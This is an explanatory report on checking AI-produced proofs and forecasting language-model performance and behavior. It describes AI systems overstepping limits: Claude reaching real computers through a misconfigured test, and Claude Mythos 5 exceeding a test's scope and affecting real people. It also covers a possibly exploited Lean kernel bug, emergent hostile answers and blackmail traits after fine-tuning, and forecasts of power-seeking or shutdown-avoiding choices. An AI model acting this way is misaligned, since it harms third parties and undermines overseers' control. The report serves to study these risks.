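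A dishonest author could add the desired theorem as an extra axiom and then "prove" it in one line. Tao (2026), in *Palomar*, therefore lists three things to confirm about a Lean result. The proof must pass the kernel, it must not use tricks such as extra axioms, and the formal statement must have the intended meaning. A program can check the first two. OpenAI packaged its matrix result for Comparator, a tool that checks whether a proof establishes exactly the given statement using only Lean's three standard axioms.

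A proof checker doesn't limit what a model does while it searches for a proof. A model that broke into another company's computers to get more processing power could still return a valid proof. Even the file containing the proof can be dangerous, because Lean is a programming language and checking a file can run code in it. When Anthropic asked the mathematician Kevin Buzzard to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, he first isolated it from the rest of his machine in case it deleted his files (Xena, *…and the proof is checked in Lean*, 2026).

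OpenAI withdrew three of its October papers because of a sign error, and none of the three had a Lean version. Maier takes this as a reason to put more weight on the formalized results. This is weak statistical evidence, because a little over half the papers had no Lean code and one error could easily have landed among them by chance. The better reason to trust the formalized results is that Lean's kernel checks every step, including the signs.

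### A false proof that Lean accepted

In the summer of 2026, Lean's kernel itself failed. On July 25, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture, and Lean accepted it. The conjecture says that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and triple it and add one when it is odd. Starting from 6, for example, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1.

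The disproof was wrong. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of "False", a statement that can never be true and from which every other statement follows. This showed that the fault was in the kernel, which dropped some parts of a certain kind of definition without checking them. The disproof had a faulty expression hidden in those parts. Lean's developers had a fix within an hour of Gopinathan's report.

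The disproof also passed nanoda, a separately written checker, because of a different bug. Nanoda's developers had fixed that bug a week before anyone reported the one in Lean, but the check used an older version. De Moura reports that Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the model had seen the report of nanoda's bug.

*Why is it all in the kernel?* (Paulson, 2026) concludes that a kernel should contain as little as possible. Paulson, who works on a rival proof assistant, also knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that the main kernel missed. But within days, OpenAI had used an AI specialized in cybersecurity to find several more bugs in Lean's kernel, and the independent checker nanoda caught all of them. A second checker is therefore useful, although two checkers can fail on the same proof.

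A model that searches for any proof the kernel will accept is in effect attacking the kernel, much as the cyclic attacker attacked KataGo. But developers can verify a kernel. *Lean4Lean* (2024) describes an early attempt, which found one bug in Lean. By October 2026, Lean came with a new kernel, con-leche, that Anthropic's Claude had written and proved consistent under a human expert's supervision. De Moura explains in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026) that this proof rules out programming mistakes in the kernel but not in the software that compiles and runs it. The proof also assumes that ordinary set theory is consistent, and it was checked by Lean's official kernel, so users still have to trust some older components.

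### When the formal statement is wrong

A perfect kernel would still accept a correct proof of the wrong statement. If the 8051 example had left out the conditions a > 1 and b > 1, Lean would accept 1 × 8051 as a proof. The theorem would still be called "composite", but the same kind of proof would work for any number, including a prime.

Mistakes of this kind are dangerous when they make a statement easier to prove, but some are self-correcting. Xena gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that says aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers when n is at least 3. It looks right, but Lean counts zero as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false and no proof of it will pass.

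Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, made such a mistake on purpose. The unproved Goldbach conjecture says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Karazoupis replaced the exact equation with a subtraction. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 6 − 20 = 0, and the primes 3 and 3 satisfied the altered statement for every even number from 6 upward. All six kernels in an online checking service accepted the proof. Trying a specific number such as 20 revealed the error, because 3 + 3 is not 20.

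Unintended gaps between papers and their Lean code are common too. Buzzard writes that for about 38 of 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, the code never states the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's conjecture, a question in algebra from 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed that it covered more, and people found the gap by reading the formal statements.

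The gap between the Lean proof and the paper's theorem is smaller for the matrix result. The Lean proof shows that the exponent is exactly 9/4 for methods that add, subtract and multiply. The paper's theorem also allows division and gives a minimum number of multiplications and divisions for each size of matrix. The minimum for 256-by-256 matrices is 131,072, a figure the Lean proof doesn't cover. The gap hardly matters for the exponent, because Volker Strassen showed in 1973 that allowing division does not change it over infinite number systems such as the real or complex numbers.

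Understanding a formal statement can take a lot of work. The company Axiom has announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite symmetries. To understand the statement, a reader needs about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked them carefully. He thinks the existence of a proof is the best evidence that the statement is right. A proof is good evidence that the list isn't missing a group, since an incomplete list would make the theorem false. It is much weaker evidence that no definition is too broad, because an overly broad definition could make the theorem easier to prove.

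A correct formal statement can also come with a faulty written proof. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, argue that this can happen because the AI may change the argument while translating it. They found that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, does not follow its written one. They also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem. Like Rice's theorem, this is a worst-case result, and clear writing can avoid much of the difficulty. The formal theorem rests on the Lean proof alone, so the mismatch does not undermine it, but readers of the written proof cannot assume that Lean has checked its argument.

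### Correct proofs that nobody understands

Mathematicians usually want to know why a theorem is true, partly so that they can reuse the idea. The kernel checks only whether the proof is valid. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen complains that one AI-written paper covers routine preparation at length and then introduces its key idea deep in the text, without comment. Yuen writes that the result's Lean proof "doesn't give me any understanding".

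The people who release a proof may not know everything in it. OpenAI's matrix paper also contains a new result about circuits of simple logic gates, on a problem open since the 1970s. It shows that a circuit that detects whether a list contains a repeated item must grow faster than the list. According to *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* (Faisal, 2026), nobody at OpenAI had noticed this result, and two outside mathematicians pointed it out.

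OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* calls the company's manuscripts "raw research data". OpenAI has asked outside experts to organize groups to work through the October 26 results. Experts can come to understand a result quickly when it interests them. OpenAI released its 9/4 method for multiplying matrices on October 2. Amir Shpilka published *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (2026) on October 27, and by the end of November several other mathematicians had re-proved or extended the result. Few of the hundreds of other papers are likely to get that much attention.

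### Which other tasks have cheap checks

An answer is easy to check when someone can say exactly what counts as correct and the answer comes with enough information to confirm it. Some tasks meet only one of these conditions, or neither.

| Task | How to check an answer | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Factor a number | Multiply the factors | One calculation |
| Find an input that gets bad advice from a collision-avoidance network | Run the network on it | One run |
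| Prove a formal theorem | Run the kernel | Minutes for all of Mathlib, but far more memory than a home computer has for the longest proofs |
| Write a program that meets a specification | Run the kernel on a proof that it does | Similar, once someone has written the specification and the proof |
| Find the best move in a complicated chess position | Search the replies | Usually impossible to complete |
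| Predict a protein's structure | Measure it | Months or years |
| Give good medical or political advice | Wait for results, which people may interpret differently | No agreed test |

The chess row shows that a precise definition of success is not enough. The rules determine the best move, but for most positions nobody knows of a proof short enough to check.

Software is the most promising extension. Lorica (2026), in *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?*, interviews de Moura about using machine-checked proofs for programs that AI writes. The difficulty is again in stating what to prove. If a specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list meets it. The specification must also require the output to contain the same items as the input, and for sorting those two conditions are enough. People can state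 some requirements for a hospital records program exactly, such as that it never deletes a patient's file, but they would struggle to write a formula for whether its summaries mislead a doctor.

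## Forecasting the performance of language models

Most of the work that people give to language models has no proof checker to catch wrong answers. Anyone who relies on a model for such work needs some idea beforehand of how well it will do. That can mean forecasting any of three things:

- the training loss of a model that nobody has built yet
- the model's score on a test with many questions
- the model's success or failure on one particular task

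Forecasts of loss and test scores predict results, as Elo ratings do for chess engines. Forecasting success on a single task is a form of failure prediction. All three kinds of forecast concern how well a model performs, not whether it will misbehave, and can be made without predicting the words it will write.

### Training loss

A language model learns by predicting text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. If the model gave probability p to the token that came next, its loss on that token is −ln p. A probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, and a probability of 0.135 gives a loss of about 2. Researchers average the loss over a large amount of text.

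Training a large model is expensive, so developers want to know the loss in advance. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that loss falls along a smooth curve as developers increase model size, the amount of training text and computing power. In *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, Nguyen (2026) counts these scaling laws among the few theories of deep learning that predict results far beyond the experiments they are based on.

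*Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) gives a common form of the law:

L(C) = L∞ + A × C^(−α)

C is the computing power used for training. L∞ is the loss that would remain even with unlimited computing power, because no model can predict text perfectly. Developers estimate L∞, A and α from small pilot runs.

Suppose three pilot runs, each with ten times as much computing power as the one before, end with losses of 2.70, 2.50 and 2.34, and the floor is 1.70. The losses exceed the floor by 1.00, 0.80 and 0.64, so the excess shrinks by a fifth with each tenfold increase. A model with 100 times the computing power of the largest pilot should have an excess of 0.64 × 0.8 × 0.8, about 0.41, and a loss of 2.11.

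A developer who left out the floor would see the whole loss shrink by about 7 percent with each tenfold increase in computing power, and would forecast a loss of 2.03. For a model with a million times the computing power of the largest pilot, the forecast would be 1.52, which is impossible because it is below the floor. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) reports this mistake with real models, where leaving out the floor made the forecast 0.50 too low for a model with 12 billion weights.

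With a suitable formula, forecasts are now very accurate. In the same work, researchers fitted two formulas to 221 training runs of models with up to 4 billion weights, then predicted the loss of larger models with average errors of 1.3 and 0.8 percent. *Skaling* (2026) reports an average error of 0.6 percent on 112 expensive runs, about a quarter that of the widely used 2022 Chinchilla law.

These percentages make the forecasts look slightly more accurate than they are, because the floor makes up most of the loss. In the example, an error of 1 percent is about 0.02, while the last tenfold increase in computing power lowers the loss by only 0.10, so the error is about a fifth of the improvement.

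The forecasts also depend on training conditions. According to *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), researchers can predict loss much better for the best training settings than across all settings. *InfoLaw* (2026) shows, for models with up to 7 billion weights, that the traditional law is too optimistic about large models when developers mix text of different quality and repeat some of it. Uncertainty also grows with the distance between the pilot runs and the planned model.

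Even so, loss is the easiest of the three to forecast, because it is an average over a huge number of predictions, much as the temperature of an office is an average over its air molecules.

### Test scores

Few users care about a model's loss, and loss doesn't determine how well the model does their tasks. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites evidence that models with nearly identical loss can differ substantially in how well they perform practical tasks.

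Researchers disagree about whether test scores follow scaling laws of their own. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) reanalyzed data from earlier studies and found no predictable law in most cases. Some scores fell as models grew, some showed no trend, and some jumped. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) reports that scores on several popular tests do rise predictably with computing power.

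A scaling law may hold for some tests and not for others. Forecasts are also more accurate when the method is more flexible than a fixed formula. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trained a neural network on the earlier scores of many models. The network predicted accuracy on 66 tasks with an average error of about 2 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for a standard curve.

*Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) found that forecasts were useful only when some of the pilot models had at least about a hundredth of the target model's computing power. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that training a model specifically for a test can make scores look more predictable while making older and newer models harder to compare.

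People can forecast scores without any formula. In a survey around the start of 2025, 421 people, most of whom had some experience in AI, forecast the best scores that models would reach by the end of the year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares the median forecasts with the results:

| Test | Score at time of forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
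| RE-Bench: machine-learning problems, where human experts score 1 | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing problems in real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: cybersecurity competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

These forecasts were good considering how fast the scores were rising, although the Cybench forecast was off by 20 points. The FrontierMath forecast is slightly less impressive than it looks, because OpenAI's new o3 model soon raised the starting score to 24 percent.

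The same people did worse at forecasting what the scores would lead to. They expected three leading AI companies to have a combined annualized revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

### A second model that predicts success

A model's score of 80 percent on a test doesn't show which tasks it will fail. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) sets out a framework for predicting this, in which a base system performs the tasks and a second model uses features of each task to estimate the chance that the base system will succeed.

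The second model can make these predictions without being able to do the task. A forecaster who knows that Leela's network often errs with a queen against a rook can predict that it is likely to make a mistake there without knowing the right move. Vinge's principle therefore doesn't rule out this kind of prediction.

The framework's main example involves six imaginary self-driving systems, each with an average performance of 62.5 percent. They differ in where they fail:

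| System | What a forecaster needs to know |
|---|---|
| A | How winding the road is |
| B | How foggy it is |
| C and D | Both |
| E and F | Neither helps much, at least in any simple way |

A passenger can look at a map to decide whether to make a trip with system A, but has little information beyond the average when using system E.

One way to measure the difference is the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose each trip either succeeds or fails. A forecaster who says 62.5 percent before every trip gets an average of

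0.625 × 0.375² + 0.375 × 0.625² ≈ 0.234

for all six systems. With a map, the forecaster could get close to zero for system A but not for system E.

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* defines a system's unpredictability as the best average score that any predictor of a given type and budget can achieve. By this definition, unpredictability depends partly on who is predicting. System E might become predictable if someone found the right feature, just as KataGo's losses did once people knew to look for rings. But true randomness limits how accurate any forecast can be. For a coin that lands heads 70 percent of the time, even the best forecaster has an average Brier score of 0.21.

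Predictability is useful when people can decline the tasks that a system would fail. It has little value alone, since a system that always fails is perfectly predictable. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* describes an early test in which a small predictor estimated the chance that GPT-3 would reformat a piece of data correctly. Declining every task with an estimated chance of success below 1 percent avoided 46 percent of the failures and lost only 1.5 percent of the correct answers. Accuracy was 69.2 percent on the remaining tasks, compared with 55.2 percent on all tasks.

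GPT-3's own confidence was a slightly better guide than the predictor, but obtaining it required running GPT-3 on the task first. Neither method gave a bound, since nearly a third of the accepted answers were still wrong.

### Rating what a task demands

It can be hard to tell what makes a question difficult for a language model. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) introduces 18 scales for rating what a question demands, including logical reasoning, several kinds of knowledge, and understanding other people's minds. Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to "5 or above".

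One example is a classic puzzle about false beliefs. Sally puts a marble in a basket, and Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away. Where will Sally look for it? The puzzle might rate 4 for understanding minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

A model's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. Suppose a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a question has demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail, because its ability on the second scale is 2 and the question's demand on that scale is 4.

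The researchers used a language model to rate 16,108 questions from 63 tasks, then gave the questions to 15 models. For each model, they trained a small predictor on the ratings and a measure of how hard the answer was to guess. They tested the predictors on new questions of familiar kinds, on tasks left out of training, and on whole benchmarks (published sets of tests) left out of training.

| Questions | AUROC | Calibration error |
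|---|---:|---:|
| Familiar kinds | 0.84 | 0.01 |
| New tasks | 0.81 | 0.02 |
| New benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.04 |

AUROC is the chance that a predictor gives a randomly chosen success a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. On new benchmarks, the predictors ranked the failure above the success in about one pair in four. Calibration error is the average gap between the estimated chance of success and the actual success rate.

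This method predicts failures well enough to be useful, and much better than a model's average score, which gives every question the same estimate. It also worked better on new tasks than fine-tuning a language model to predict success from the text of the question, which gave an AUROC of 0.79.

The results are less encouraging for strong models. On new benchmarks, AUROC fell most for models trained to reason step by step, by 0.05 to 0.11. Zhou and colleagues attribute this partly to a shortage of hard questions. The strongest model they tested was OpenAI's o1, which is far behind the models of late 2026, so questions hard enough to show where current models fail would be even harder to find.

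### Repeating a success

A 2024 study in *Nature* by Lexin Zhou and colleagues found that the GPT and LLaMA models of the time failed more often on tasks that people rated as harder, but even the larger models still failed on some tasks that people find easy. There was therefore no level of difficulty below which users could trust the models without checking. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* adds that people made poor use of difficulty when they tried to spot the models' errors.

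A model can also succeed at a task once and fail at it the next time. Suppose two agents each succeed in 80 percent of their attempts at a set of 100 tasks. The first always solves the same 80 tasks and always fails the remaining 20, while the second has an 80 percent chance of solving any task on each attempt. If both try every task five times, the first will solve 80 tasks all five times, but the second will solve only about 33 that consistently, because 0.8⁵ is about 0.33. For this reason, *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) measures the share of tasks that an agent solves every time as well as its average success rate.

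Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 five times on each task. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, which involves web browsing and working with files, and 26 from τ-bench, which simulates customer service for an airline. If p is the share of attempts at a task that succeed, they score consistency as

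(2p − 1)²

Five successes or five failures give a score of 1. Four successes out of five give 0.36, and three give only 0.04.

Consistency was low for every model. Accuracy rose substantially over the two years, but overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to approach a task, so their attempts vary more. Rewording an instruction without changing its meaning also lowered many models' success rates, although most performed well despite simulated technical faults.

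The researchers had turned off the random choice of words where possible. The results still varied, because busy servers may do the same arithmetic in a different order, and tiny rounding differences can change the next word. A copy of a model therefore predicts its exact output only if it also reproduces the order of the arithmetic and the rounding.

The researchers also asked each agent how confident it was after finishing a task. Calibration had improved noticeably in recent models, especially Anthropic's Claude models. In 2023, by contrast, OpenAI reported that training with human feedback had made a model's calibration worse.

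Good calibration doesn't necessarily help users find an agent's failures. An agent that succeeds 70 percent of the time and always states 70 percent confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help users decide which results to check. Agents' ability to tell their successes from their failures improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where it got worse in some of the newest models.

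The study covers only two benchmarks, and τ-bench contributed few tasks, so small differences between models may be due to chance. It also predates Anthropic's Fable models and OpenAI's GPT-6. But it is good evidence that, up to mid-2026, more accurate models were not automatically consistent.

### Long tasks

Small error rates matter much more in tasks with many steps. If an agent has a 99 percent chance of getting each step right, and any mistake ruins the task, its chance of completing 100 steps is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent.

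| Chance of getting each step right | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% | almost 0 |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

Forecasting errors grow in the same way. If the true chance of success per step is 98 percent and a forecaster estimates 99 percent, the forecast for 100 steps will be 37 percent, but the true figure will be 13 percent.

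The middle column also shows one way test scores can jump while a model improves steadily. Cutting the error per step from 5 percent to 1 percent and then to 0.1 percent raises success on a 100-step task from almost zero to 90 percent.

The calculation assumes that mistakes are independent and that the agent never recovers from one, but real agents can check their work. If an agent makes a mistake in 1 percent of steps but notices and repairs nine out of ten, its chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37 to 90 percent. Forecasting success on a long task therefore requires knowing both how often an agent makes mistakes and how often it catches them.

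### The Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on long tasks that clients paid freelancers to do, such as animating a product, drawing a floor plan or arranging a song. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* describes 240 projects in 23 fields, totaling over 6,000 hours of professional work. Human judges compare the agent's work with the professional's, and the score is the share of projects on which they rate the agent's work at least as good.

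Ren, Hausenloy and colleagues (2025) introduced the index in October 2025, when the best agent scored 2.5 percent. By February 2026, the best score had risen to about 4 percent. In *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reasonably expected models to take longer to approach the maximum on this index than on two similar tests, where the best scores were already 30 and 74 percent.

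The score then rose quickly. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8 percent within eight months of the index's release. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3 percent in November 2026. Professionals still did better on most projects, so the model was not superhuman by this measure.

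Simple extrapolation would not have given a reliable forecast. Applying the growth rate between October and February to the next nine months would have given about 13 percent for November. By June, with Fable 5's score available, a straight line from October would have given 24 percent and a constant growth rate 50 percent. The actual score was between the two, but nothing in the earlier scores indicated which method would be more accurate.

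Forecasters who work on this full-time have had similar trouble. On January 14, 2026, one of them predicted how good AI would be at software engineering by the end of the year. About a month later, the same forecaster wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that these predictions "already feel much too conservative".

Part of the rise in the index came from better testing conditions. Brand and Burnham explain that the first agents had only an hour per project, on computers with little relevant software. By the time Fable 5 was tested, agents had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent to criticize their work. A good forecast would have had to anticipate these changes as well as the new models. These testing changes probably don't explain the whole rise, because Anthropic reports a score of only 17.9 percent for Fable 5.1, the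 version before Fable 5.2.

The index also shows that the time a task takes humans can be a poor guide to its difficulty for AI. In the tests of Fable 5 and two other models, success did not fall on tasks that had taken professionals longer. Agents finished in minutes some coding and digital art that would have taken a person hours, but failed at transcribing music, which a skilled person can do quickly. This doesn't contradict the arithmetic of long tasks, because hours of human work don't measure the number of steps at which an agent might fail. But nobody can forecast success on this kind of work from human hours alone.

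Even the current score is hard to measure automatically. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it until its overall pass rate for earlier models matched the human judges' 3.3 percent. The AI judge then passed 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges passed 6.3 percent. For Claude Opus 4.8, the figures were 18.8 and 8.3 percent. The AI judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order.

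One of GPT-5.5's projects shows how such a judge can go wrong. The client wanted realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom, based on a 3D model. GPT-5.5 made an attractive picture with an image generator, but its 3D model was malformed. To notice this, a judge had to open the 3D model in the right software and inspect it, which AI agents were still bad at. The adjustment had worked for weaker AI models but not for stronger ones, and this kind of distribution shift would also threaten any predictor of success trained on older models.

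## Forecasting the behavior of language models in new situations

A model can fail at a task harmlessly, by returning a wrong answer, or harmfully, by deleting files or breaking into someone's computer. Its success rate doesn't distinguish between these kinds of failure. Developers therefore also try to forecast what a model will do, including in situations they have never tested.

### What past behavior can rule out

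In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Alexis Bellot, Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt of Google DeepMind prove how much an observer can learn about an agent's decisions in a new environment from its decisions in an old one. They call an agent weakly predictable if the observer can rule out at least one decision, and strongly predictable if only one decision remains. Weak predictability may be enough for safety if the observer can rule out the dangerous decisions.

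The proof assumes that the agent acts as if it had an internal model of causes and effects, and that it picks the decision that is best according to this model. It also assumes that the agent is competent, meaning that its model is right about the effects of every decision in its training environment. The observer knows what the agent is trying to achieve and has seen the results of every decision in that environment, but cannot look inside the agent.

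In the main example, a medical AI chooses between treatments A and B to help as many patients as possible recover. Recovery also depends on blood pressure, which is at level 0 or 1. There are five equally common types of patient, and neither the AI nor the observer can tell them apart. Doctors then consider using the AI for patients who take a second drug, which sets everyone's blood pressure to level 1. The last two columns of the table show two models the AI might have of what would happen to these patients.

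| Patient type | Natural level | What works in training | What works at level 1, first model | What works at level 1, second model |
|---|---:|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | B | B | B |
| 2 | 0 | B | Neither | A |
| 3 | 0 | A | B | A |
| 4 | 1 | Both | Both | Both |
| 5 | 0 | Neither | B | A |

In training, B works for three types and A for two, so the AI prescribes B. With the second drug, an AI that has the first model will still prescribe B, because it expects B to work for four types and A for one. An AI that has the second model will switch to A, because it expects A to work for four types and B for two. Both models fit everything the observer has seen.

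The training data show how types 1 and 4 respond at level 1, because their blood pressure was already at that level, but not how the other three types would. If only A worked for those three, A would work for four of the five types and B for two. If only B worked for them, B would work for all five and A for one. The AI's estimate could therefore be anything from A being better by 40 percentage points to B being better by 80.

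When the AI has no information about individual patients, the observer can rule out A if and only if

P_B(r, z) − P_A(r, z) > 1 − P_A(z)

Here z is the new level of blood pressure. P_A(z) is the share of patients on treatment A who were already at that level in training, and P_A(r, z) is the share who were at that level and recovered. The left side is B's demonstrated lead, and the right side is the unknown share, meaning the share of patients about whom there is no evidence. In the example, the lead is 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 and the unknown share is 0.6, so the observer cannot rule out A. If 90 percent of patients had been at level 1 in training and B's lead were still 0.2, the unknown share would be 0.1. The observer could then rule out A, and since there are only two treatments, the AI would be strongly predictable.

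None of this depends on the agent being more intelligent than the observer. Vinge's principle rests on limits to what the observer can compute, but here even an observer with unlimited computing power would lack the evidence to decide.

Bellot and colleagues also vary the assumptions. If the agent is competent in several environments, the range of possible beliefs narrows. If its beliefs about the training environment can be slightly wrong, the range widens, and in one calculation A's largest possible lead grows from 40 to 55 points. If the agent knows that something about blood pressure has changed but not what, the observer can't rule out any decision, however much past behavior they have seen. The same is true if training has taught the agent to pursue a goal other than the intended one and the observer doesn't know how the two goals are related.

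Developers can also use sources of evidence that the theorem doesn't cover, by running a copy of the agent in the new environment, inspecting its internals, or changing how they train it. It is also unclear how well language models fit the theorem's assumptions. If a model's choices don't follow from a stable picture of the world, the theorem doesn't apply to it, and predicting it from past behavior may be even harder.

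### Forecasting rare behavior from small samples

A test can also miss a failure because it includes too few queries. Developers may try a few thousand queries before releasing a model, while users send billions a day. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to forecast failures that are too rare to show up in testing.

Because of the randomness in a language model's choice of words, a query that it refuses 99,999 times may still get a harmful answer the next time. The researchers call the chance of this the query's elicitation probability, p. To estimate it, they can ask for many answers to the same query. If they are interested in one particular answer, they can instead calculate the probability that the model gives to each of its words in turn, which takes far less computing power. The forecast then works as follows:

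1. Estimate p for every query in the test, and convert it to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p). Higher probabilities give higher scores.
2. Take the ten highest scores. For each one, find S(ψ), the share of test queries that score higher.
3. Fit a straight line, ln S(ψ) = aψ + b. The slope a is negative, because high scores are rare.
4. Extend the line to the score that only one query in n would exceed, which is Q(n) = −(ln n + b)/a.
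5. Convert this score back into a probability, p = exp(−exp(−Q)).

The straight line is an assumption. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values in a large sample follow one of three distributions, and this line corresponds to one of them, the Gumbel.

Suppose a developer tests 1,000 queries. The top 1 percent have an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁸, and the top 0.1 percent have at least 10⁻⁶. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 8 to 6. If the straight-line trend continues, it shrinks by a quarter of its current value with each further tenfold increase in queries.

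| Number of queries | Riskiest query's chance of a harmful answer |
|---:|---:|
| 100 | 1 in 100 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| 10,000 | 1 in 32,000 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 2,400 |
| 1 million | 1 in 340 |

The developer would almost certainly see no harmful answers during the test, but could forecast that some queries in a larger release would produce them fairly often. Even if each of 100,000 queries had only a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one would be about 63 percent.

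To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries asking how to make each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. Across all settings, 72 percent of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, but the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, so some forecasts must have been off by a factor of thousands. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86 percent of forecasts were within a factor of ten.

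A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, did worse. It also underestimated the risk 72 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the new method. Underestimating the risk is more dangerous than overestimating it because it may lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

The researchers also forecast how often different instructions from a business, such as telling the model to act as a health assistant, would lead it to choose a misaligned action, one its developers did not intend, such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. In samples where no instructions had made the model favor the misaligned action, forecasts of that action's highest probability were off by 14 percentage points on average, compared with 18 for the simpler method. The tests used multiple-choice questions, and a model may act differently when it has real tools.

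Such forecasts help developers decide whether to release a model, but they do not guarantee limits on its behavior. They assume that future queries come from the same source as the test queries, and Jones and colleagues checked them only for query sets up to about a thousand times the size of the test set. An adversary who adapts to the model's answers breaks that assumption. For example, extrapolating from ordinary Go games would not have revealed KataGo's weakness to rings of stones.

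A language model's behavior can depend heavily on the situation. In 2026 Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, mostly from tests and training, for cases where its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computers. Its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports four cases, or about one in 120 million transcripts, all in cybersecurity tests from the same outside partner. Claude's instructions said that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet.

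The UK AI Security Institute separately tested Claude Mythos 5 on a simulated network, with internet access deliberately switched on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organizations. The two rates are not directly comparable, because the models and the misconduct differed, and most of the 481 million transcripts probably offered no opportunity for an attack. But they are another example of how little an average rate reveals about behavior in a rare situation.

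### Training that spreads in unexpected ways

Developers cannot train a model on every situation it will encounter, so they rely on it to generalize, or carry what it has learned over to new cases. They often fail to foresee what it will carry over.

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, training it further on a small set of 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't tell the user. Afterward the model gave hostile or dangerous answers to questions unrelated to code, such as that AI should enslave humans. It did this about 20 percent of the time on a selected set of questions, while the original model never did. Training on the same code did not have this effect when the users in the examples asked for flawed code to use in a security class. Besides learning how to write flawed code, the model had apparently learned something about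 the kind of assistant that would write it without telling the user.

Removing bad examples from the training data doesn't reliably prevent this kind of spread. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied unwanted traits in a version of Google's Gemini that had learned from another model's answers. The traits included confusion about the date and a willingness to commit blackmail in a contrived scenario. For some small sets of prompts, both traits disappeared when a different model supplied the answers, but not when the researchers removed the prompts from the training data. They do not yet know which features of the data transmit these traits.

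Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found a result similar to the medical example in *Model Spec Midtraining*. They trained two models, each on documents describing a different set of values, then fine-tuned both on the same examples. The models could end up with different values, so someone who saw only the fine-tuning examples could not have predicted which values each would adopt.

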